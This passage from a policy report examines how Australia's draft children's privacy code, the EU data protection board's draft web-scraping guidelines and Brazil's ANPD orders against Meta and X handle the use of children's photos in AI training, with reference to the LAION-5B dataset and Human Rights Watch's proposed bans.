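Section 7 applies the Code to social media services, "relevant electronic services" such as messaging apps, and "designated internet services", a broad category that includes websites and cloud storage. The service must also be likely to be accessed by children or be "primarily concerned with the activities of children". The draft lists family photo-sharing apps as an example of a service concerned with children's activities, so the Code would cover this company even if only adults used its app.

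Under section 9, the company may by default collect, use or disclose only the information about a child that is "strictly necessary" to provide the service. Showing a birthday photo to grandparents doesn't require training an image generator, so the company would have to keep training off unless somebody turned it on.

Section 10 allows the company to collect the photo only if this is consistent with the child's best interests. This standard comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and requires decisions affecting children to give weight to their welfare and rights. To use the photo for a new purpose, the company generally needs consent under Section 11, and the use must also be consistent with the child's best interests. A parent's consent would not be enough if training on the photo was bad for the child.

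Section 13 lets children consent for themselves from the age of 15. For a younger child, the company must get a parent's consent and take reasonable steps to confirm that the person is a parent or guardian. Other sections limit consent to 12 months at a time, allow people to withdraw it, and stop a company from inferring it from continued use of the app. These limits suit stored photos better than trained models, because a model trained on a photo still carries its effects after the consent expires.

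Section 32 gives a child, or a parent if the child is under 15, the right to have information about the child destroyed. The company must normally respond within 30 days, or 60 for complex cases, and may refuse only on listed grounds such as legal proceedings or a threat to someone's safety. The company would have to delete the birthday photo. It is unclear whether it would also have to change a model trained on the photo, because the section leaves open whether such a model still "holds" information about the child.

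For the photo app, these rules come close to the ban that Human Rights Watch wants, but a dataset builder is in a very different position. A website that offers a dataset for download might count as a designated internet service, which the OAIC describes as a service that lets people access or receive material over the internet. But children are unlikely to visit a site that offers billions of rows of links to software developers, and such a site is not mainly concerned with children's activities. LAION would probably fall outside section 7 for this reason alone. It is also a German nonprofit, and the Code binds only organisations that Australia's Privacy Act already covers.

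The Code could partly cover large companies. DLA Piper's *Australia exposure draft of Children’s Online Privacy Code signals tougher standards* (2026) notes that the Code applies "per service". A company that runs a social network for teenagers and also scrapes the wider web would have to follow the Code when it handles the teenagers' posts. It is doubtful that the Code would also cover the scraping, because Section 7 covers a company's activities only to the extent that they consist of providing the service, and collecting training data from strangers' blogs may not count as providing it.

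In its July 2026 statement, Human Rights Watch asked that the final Code explicitly prohibit scraping children's photos and personal data for AI training. This would remove any argument about whether training is "strictly necessary" or in a child's best interests. But if the OAIC only added a sentence to the draft, the ban would have the same limits as the rest of the Code and would not cover LAION. The OAIC can extend the Code to more organisations that the Privacy Act covers, and it would also have to widen section 7.

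Some industry representatives want looser rules. *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership to the OAIC’s Consultation* (2026) comes from CIPL, a think tank within the law firm Hunton, which gets part of its funding from more than 85 companies. CIPL wants the child's best interests to be a guiding principle, as in a similar British code, rather than a condition that every collection or new use of data must meet. It points out that under the British approach, platforms have strengthened default privacy settings and changed their advertising. But those changes affect children who use a service, so they are little evidence that the approach protects children whose photos others have scraped. If the child's best interests were only a guiding principle, a developer could more easily decide that other interests outweighed them.

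CIPL's criticism of the Code's scope is stronger. The draft borrows its categories of service from Australia's Online Safety Act, and an official review of that law called the categories "narrow", "inflexible", "complicated" and "confusing". CIPL warns that they may cover services that don't need regulating and miss others that do. CIPL is mostly concerned about the burden on companies, but dataset builders are a good example of what the categories may miss.

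The OAIC must register the final Code by December 10, 2026. On December 1 its website still listed registration as a future step, so the March draft remains the best guide to the Code's contents. The draft leaves the start date blank.

### Objections to a flat ban

Applying a law that protects only children means distinguishing them from adults, which can require more data about everyone. Daly (2026) makes this objection to a US Senate bill in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The bill would create privacy rules only for children who use AI services, and Daly argues that it would lead to more data collection and make it harder for people to access lawful speech.

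Section 8 of Australia's draft would require companies to take reasonable steps to find out a user's age before they collect other information, but a company could skip this step if it gave users of all ages the same protection.

Scrapers cannot ask the people in the photos their age, because those people are not their users. To leave out children, a developer would have to run software over every picture and caption, which would mean analysing children's faces. Even the best filter that Creţu and colleagues tested missed some children, so a ban that allowed no mistakes would put almost every large scraper in breach.

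Lawmakers could require developers to make a good effort to exclude children's photos, without expecting perfection, or they could protect everyone's photos. Protecting everyone's would make age detection unnecessary, but developers would lose far more of their training data. Human Rights Watch would presumably welcome the broader rule, since it has asked Australia for AI rules with privacy protections for everyone, "and especially for children".

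A flat ban could also obstruct research, including research to protect children. Software that recognises children in photos has to be trained and tested on photos of children. Audits like the one by Hong and colleagues are less at risk. They involve downloading personal data in bulk, but Human Rights Watch's 2026 wording covers scraping "for AI training", and an audit doesn't train anything. The organisation's 2024 wording, "into AI systems", is vaguer.

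An exemption for research would solve this problem, but lawmakers would have to draft it narrowly. LAION is a nonprofit, yet companies trained image generators on its dataset. If the law exempted research organisations in general, LAION could build the same dataset again. A safer law would exempt particular uses, such as testing child-detection software on securely stored images, and forbid passing the data on.

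### Europe's case-by-case approach

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents Europe's data protection authorities, has chosen to assess scraping case by case rather than ban it. It adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* on July 7, 2026, and took comments until October 30. The guidelines explain how private organisations can scrape personal data for generative AI without breaking the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

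The EDPB agrees with Human Rights Watch that consent will rarely work. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) reports the Board's view that people who post something publicly have not consented to its use in AI training, even if their site has no robots.txt file. Human Rights Watch would forbid the scraping, but the EDPB allows a developer to rely on its "legitimate interest" if it has a lawful aim, needs the personal data to achieve it, and shows that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the developer's interest.

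Several factors in this last test would favour a child whose birthday photo is on a family blog. The EDPB asks for particular caution with minors' data and counts the risk of deepfakes against the developer. It also considers what people could reasonably expect, and few parents would have expected a blog photo to train an image generator. In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer builds a voice generator from public recordings and takes no extra steps to protect the data or limit unlawful reuse. The EDPB concludes that the developer cannot rely on legitimate interest. A developer who built an image generator from family photos without safeguards would probably fail for similar reasons.

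Safeguards could change the result. Developers can leave out sensitive sources, offer an opt-out or reduce the risk that a model memorises its training data. The guidelines suggest excluding platforms used mainly by minors, but this would not exclude parenting blogs, whose users are adults. Some of the photos Han found could therefore end up in a dataset that complied with the guidelines.

The case-by-case approach can permit a medical or safety project that a flat ban would stop, and it can treat a blurred face in a crowd differently from a captioned portrait. Its main weakness is that the developer makes the first judgment, usually without the family's knowledge, and a mistake is hard to undo. The EDPB accepts that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the Board for admitting this but finds that it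 has not always adjusted its requirements accordingly. If a regulator decides years later that the child's rights should have prevailed, the model may already be on thousands of computers. This is the best argument for a ban, or at least for a rule that developers must justify any use of children's photos to a regulator beforehand.

The European draft also does not address organisations that, like LAION, scrape data and hold it for others without intending to train models themselves, although the Board notes that data protection law can still apply to situations the draft leaves out. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) explains that a developer who obtains a ready-made dataset is responsible for its own use of the data, and so may want to check where the data came from. A company that trained on LAION-5B could not simply refer a parent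 to LAION for questions about the company's own use of a child's data.

Sidley adds that good practice may include publishing a searchable list of the web addresses of scraped pages. Parents could then check whether the list includes their family blog, without waiting for a researcher like Han to come across it.

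## Brazil's orders to Meta and X on children's data

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta in July 2024 and X that December to stop training AI on children's data, more than a year before Australia and the EU published their drafts. Human Rights Watch's findings on LAION-5B concerned links that a nonprofit had gathered from across the web, whereas Meta and X already held their users' posts. The ANPD had to decide whether the companies could use those posts in a way that the people who wrote them had never expected.

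### What Meta's new policy allowed

In May 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy worldwide so it could train its generative AI model, Llama 3, on Facebook and Instagram posts. Lima and Augustini explain in *O caso ANPD v. Meta* that the change covered photos, videos and captions but not private messages.

Meta told European users about the change by email and in its apps, and they could reach the objection form in three clicks. It still had to pause the plan in Europe on June 14, after Ireland's data protection regulator objected. In Brazil, Meta sent no notice, and Instagram users had to take eight steps to object: open the menu, scroll down to "About", choose the privacy policy, open a second menu, select "Other policies and articles", find the heading on generative AI, follow a link to the right to object, and fill in a form that asked for a reason.

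The policy took effect on June 26. That day Idec (2024), a Brazilian consumer group, wrote to the ANPD and two other authorities, objecting that Meta had neither specified a purpose for the training nor obtained users' consent.

### The order of July 2

Six days later the ANPD issued a preventive measure, an interim order that stops a practice while the authority investigates. The ANPD suspected Meta of breaking the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law, which requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. Meta relied on "legitimate interest", a ground that Europe's regulators also allow for some scraping. Miriam Wimmer, the ANPD director who handled the case, saw strong signs that this ground did not cover Meta's training, according to a passage quoted in Data Privacy Brasil's *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024).

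Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* explains the reasoning. Under the LGPD, a company cannot rely on legitimate interest to use sensitive data, such as information about a person's religion, politics or health, and ordinary photos and posts can reveal all of these. For other data, a company must respect people's legitimate expectations. Brazilians had posted mainly to keep in touch with family and friends, in some cases long before Meta changed its policy, so they could not have expected the company to train AI on their posts. This requirement is closely related to purpose limitation, the rule that a company may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one.

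The ANPD also objected to the lack of notice and the eight-step opt-out. In 2021, after WhatsApp changed its privacy policy, the agency had already told Meta to make information about users' rights easier to find.

Article 14 of the LGPD requires any use of children's data to be in their best interests. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a company can still rely on legitimate interest, but it must document how it weighed that interest against the child's and show that the use poses no excessive risk. Meta's policy did not explain how AI training would benefit children and included no measures to reduce the risks to them.

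Lima and Augustini read the vote more strictly, as requiring specific consent from a parent, and Human Rights Watch reads the law the same way. Under this reading, even a simple opt-out would not be enough if Meta asks to train on children's data again. Meta could try to pass the balancing test only if the law allows legitimate interest.

The order covered all of Meta's products and protected people who didn't use them, such as someone who appears in a friend's photo. Campos Thomaz Advogados' *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data* adds that Meta had to remove the passage on AI training from its policy and send the ANPD a signed declaration that the training had stopped. Meta had five working days to comply before facing a fine of 50,000 reais (about US$9,000) a day. A year of fines would have totaled about US$3.3 million, very little for a company with 102 million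 active Facebook users in Brazil, so the fine alone can hardly explain why Meta cooperated.

Meta replied that it was following Brazilian privacy law and that the decision was "a step backwards for innovation". It also suspended its AI assistant in Brazil, according to TRPlane, and asked the ANPD to reconsider. On July 10 the ANPD refused, because Meta had promised protective measures without giving dates or evidence that they were in place. But it gave Meta five more business days to certify that it had stopped, accepting that this was "technically unfeasible" by the first deadline.

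### Human Rights Watch's part in the decision

The order came 22 days after Human Rights Watch published its findings on Brazilian children. Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Prevents Meta from Using People to Power Its AI* says that two of the ANPD's arguments, on children's privacy and on purpose limitation, "reflected" the organisation's recommendations. The arguments are indeed similar to the recommendations, but some press coverage went further and described the organisation's work as the cause of the ban. Candid.Technology reported that the ban "stems from" its investigation.

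There is little evidence that Human Rights Watch's research caused the ANPD's decision against Meta. Lima and Augustini go through Wimmer's vote item by item, say that Idec's complaint prompted the ANPD to act, and do not mention Human Rights Watch. Future of Privacy Forum says the ANPD opened the case on its own initiative, which also leaves Human Rights Watch without a direct role. The Irish regulator had just objected to the same Meta policy, and both of the arguments that Human Rights Watch recognised rest on rules already in the LGPD. The ANPD could easily have reached the same decision even if nobody had looked at LAION-5B.

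The findings may still have helped indirectly by making children's photos a public issue in Brazil in the weeks before the vote. Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights group, linked its statement on the decision to an earlier item about an AI platform that used Brazilian children's images without permission. Campaigners therefore connected the two subjects, but the ANPD may not have.

### The compliance plan of August 30

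On August 30 the ANPD accepted a compliance plan from Meta and lifted the order for adults' data, but kept the ban on using the data of under-18s. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before the training began, and to offer a simpler objection form that people without an account could also use. It also promised to replace identifying details with codes before training and to guard against attempts to reverse this. Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024) reported that the notices started going out on September 3.

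The ANPD put off deciding whether legitimate interest is a valid ground for AI training until its main investigation. The Future of Privacy Forum says it is also unclear whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' posts, including children's, before July, and what would happen to that data. It adds that the decision gives no details of how Meta would keep children's data out of AI training in future.

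### A child's photo on a parent's account

Two sources describe the remaining bar on Meta's use of children's data differently. Future of Privacy Forum says it applies to data from individuals under 18, which could include a child's picture on anybody's account. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, describes Meta's commitment more narrowly, as not using data "from accounts of minors". If a mother posted a public Instagram photo of her four-year-old son, who has no account, that commitment would not cover it.

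In September 2024 Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director, told an Australian Senate inquiry that Meta did not use the accounts of under-18s, but acknowledged that it did use public photos of children on their parents' accounts. When Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on Europeans' public posts, it again based exclusions on the account holder's age. It has not described a different practice for Brazil, so the Recife photo probably goes into the training data unless the mother makes it private or objects.

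A rule based on accounts protects a 15-year-old who posts selfies, but not babies and small children, because adults post their photos. Many of the photos that Han found show children this young. Lima and Augustini also raise this problem, noting that Brazilian parents commonly share pictures of their children online.

The LGPD supports the broader reading because it protects the person the data identifies, whoever uploaded it. ANPD staff reasoned this way in a January 2026 technical note on Grok. They wrote that Grok's image editing affected people who did not use X, since anyone could upload their pictures, though they were discussing sexualised images, not training. The ANPD is not known to have ruled on children's photos in adults' accounts, in the Meta case or any other.

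Under the broader reading, Meta would have to search adults' photos for children, which would involve errors and extra analysis of faces. The alternative is to rely on parents to object. That would put the responsibility on families, as LAION wanted, although Meta at least has to tell its users about the training.

### The order to X

Without telling users, X had turned on a setting that let it train Grok on their posts. A user noticed in July 2024, and the ANPD started investigating that month. X stopped using Europeans' data in September after European regulators complained, but in October it changed its policy to also let other companies train AI on X users' data. Agência Brasil (2024) reported that the ANPD then issued an alert about the new terms, which were to take effect on November 15, and warned that it might take further measures.

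In mid-December the ANPD gave X five business days to stop using data from under-18s in Brazil to train generative AI. Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Bans X from Using Children to Power Its AI* adds that X could no longer share children's data with third parties for such training. This matters because X can't control what another company does with a child's posts. According to MLex's *Brazil's ANPD orders X to stop processing minors' data* (2024), X also had to disable the data-sharing options for users under 18 and mention the restriction in its privacy policy or help pages.

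The order also protected adults. It gave X 10 business days to remove terms that let it collect and use Brazilians' data for unspecified purposes. Brownpipe, a privacy software company, reports that the ANPD objected to the phrase "for any purpose" and told X to exclude data from private accounts.

Human Rights Watch called the order the latest in a series of "powerful moves" and urged other governments to follow Brazil. But the group describes the ban as covering X's "child users", so this order, too, may not cover a photo of a small child on a parent's account.

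X does not appear to have replied publicly. During the investigation, it told the ANPD that it had measures to stop Grok from giving inappropriate answers, including ones that repeat memorised training data, and that its safety team considered the overall risks minimal. In January 2026, the ANPD's staff noted that these measures covered only text, and that the many reports of sexualised images of women and children suggested X had underestimated the risks.

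### How the two cases stand

Neither investigation is known to have ended in a final decision. The ANPD's staff still treated the X training case as a separate proceeding in January 2026, when they proposed a new investigation into Grok's sexualised images. The ANPD reported in its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) that it had concluded no sanction proceedings in 2025. The six it finished in 2024 had taken an average of 609 days. It had long relied on staff borrowed from other public bodies, and it expected 213 temporary employees in 2026.

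The ANPD has since shown that it can impose large penalties. CADE Project's *Brazil's Data Protection watchdog fines TikTok* reports that in August 2026 the ANPD fined TikTok's owner, ByteDance, 153.7 million reais over its handling of minors' data and ordered it to delete the data it had collected unlawfully. At 50,000 reais a day, Meta's fines would have taken more than eight years to reach that amount. ByteDance could still appeal.

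The interim orders worked much faster than a full case would have. Meta had to stop within weeks and was allowed to resume only with adults' data. But interim orders leave the hardest questions for later, including whether a company must delete data it has already used, and those questions are still open in Brazil.

The orders also don't cover scraping by outsiders, although the LGPD applies in principle to a developer who copies photos from a Brazilian family's blog. The ANPD had planned to issue guidance on scraping in the first half of 2025, then postponed it to the first half of 2026.

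### What Human Rights Watch asked for and what Brazil has passed

In September 2024 Human Rights Watch made a submission to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which was preparing to review Brazil's record. The group asked the committee to congratulate Brazil on the Meta order and to ask how the government was checking that Meta complied. It also wanted to know whether Brazil would help children obtain a remedy for the scraping of their photos.

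The organisation considered the LGPD too weak to protect children. It wanted Brazil's planned AI law and national AI plan to include the two bans and the right to a remedy that it had asked Australia for. It also asked for privacy protections in a national policy on children's rights online, which the government had delayed.

Brazil passed the ECA Digital, a statute on children online, in September 2025. Data Privacy Brasil's *Análise dos atos normativos de implementação do ECA Digital* (2026) explains that a decree established the national policy in March 2026. The statute applies to digital products and services that are aimed at children or that children are likely to use. Companies must build in safeguards against sexual exploitation, assess risks continually and remove illegal content. The statute also has rules on age checks, parental supervision, games and advertising.

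None of this bans scraping. Much like Australia's draft code, the statute probably doesn't cover a dataset such as LAION-5B, because children are unlikely to use it. It requires platforms to work to prevent sexual deepfakes of children, but it doesn't generally ban altering a child's picture. Platforms must also remove content that violates children's rights when a victim or parent reports it, without waiting for a court order. This rule can help a girl whose classmates post a fake of her, but not a child whose photo is in a training dataset, because there is no post to report.

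The ANPD enforces the statute. MLex's *Brazil’s ANPD begins monitoring digital platforms, AI tools, app stores* (2026) reports that the ANPD began its first checks in August with a review of 22 services, including Instagram, Facebook, X, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Gemini.

Brazil's existing data protection law, the LGPD, may restrict deepfakes more than Human Rights Watch assumed. In their note on Grok, the ANPD's staff argued that a synthetic image of an identifiable person is personal data, so making one uses that person's data and needs a legal ground. They also argued that the platform shares responsibility even when a user requests the fake, because it chose to build the tool into its service. When they tested Grok with photos of a colleague, it changed the clothes and put the colleague in a sexualised setting. If the ANPD's board accepts the staff's reasoning, the LGPD could also cover non-sexual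 fakes of children.

The version of Brazil's pending AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 would prohibit AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also let people challenge some decisions that high-risk AI systems make about them. These provisions partly meet the demands on likenesses and remedies, but this version does not include the ban on scraping children's data.
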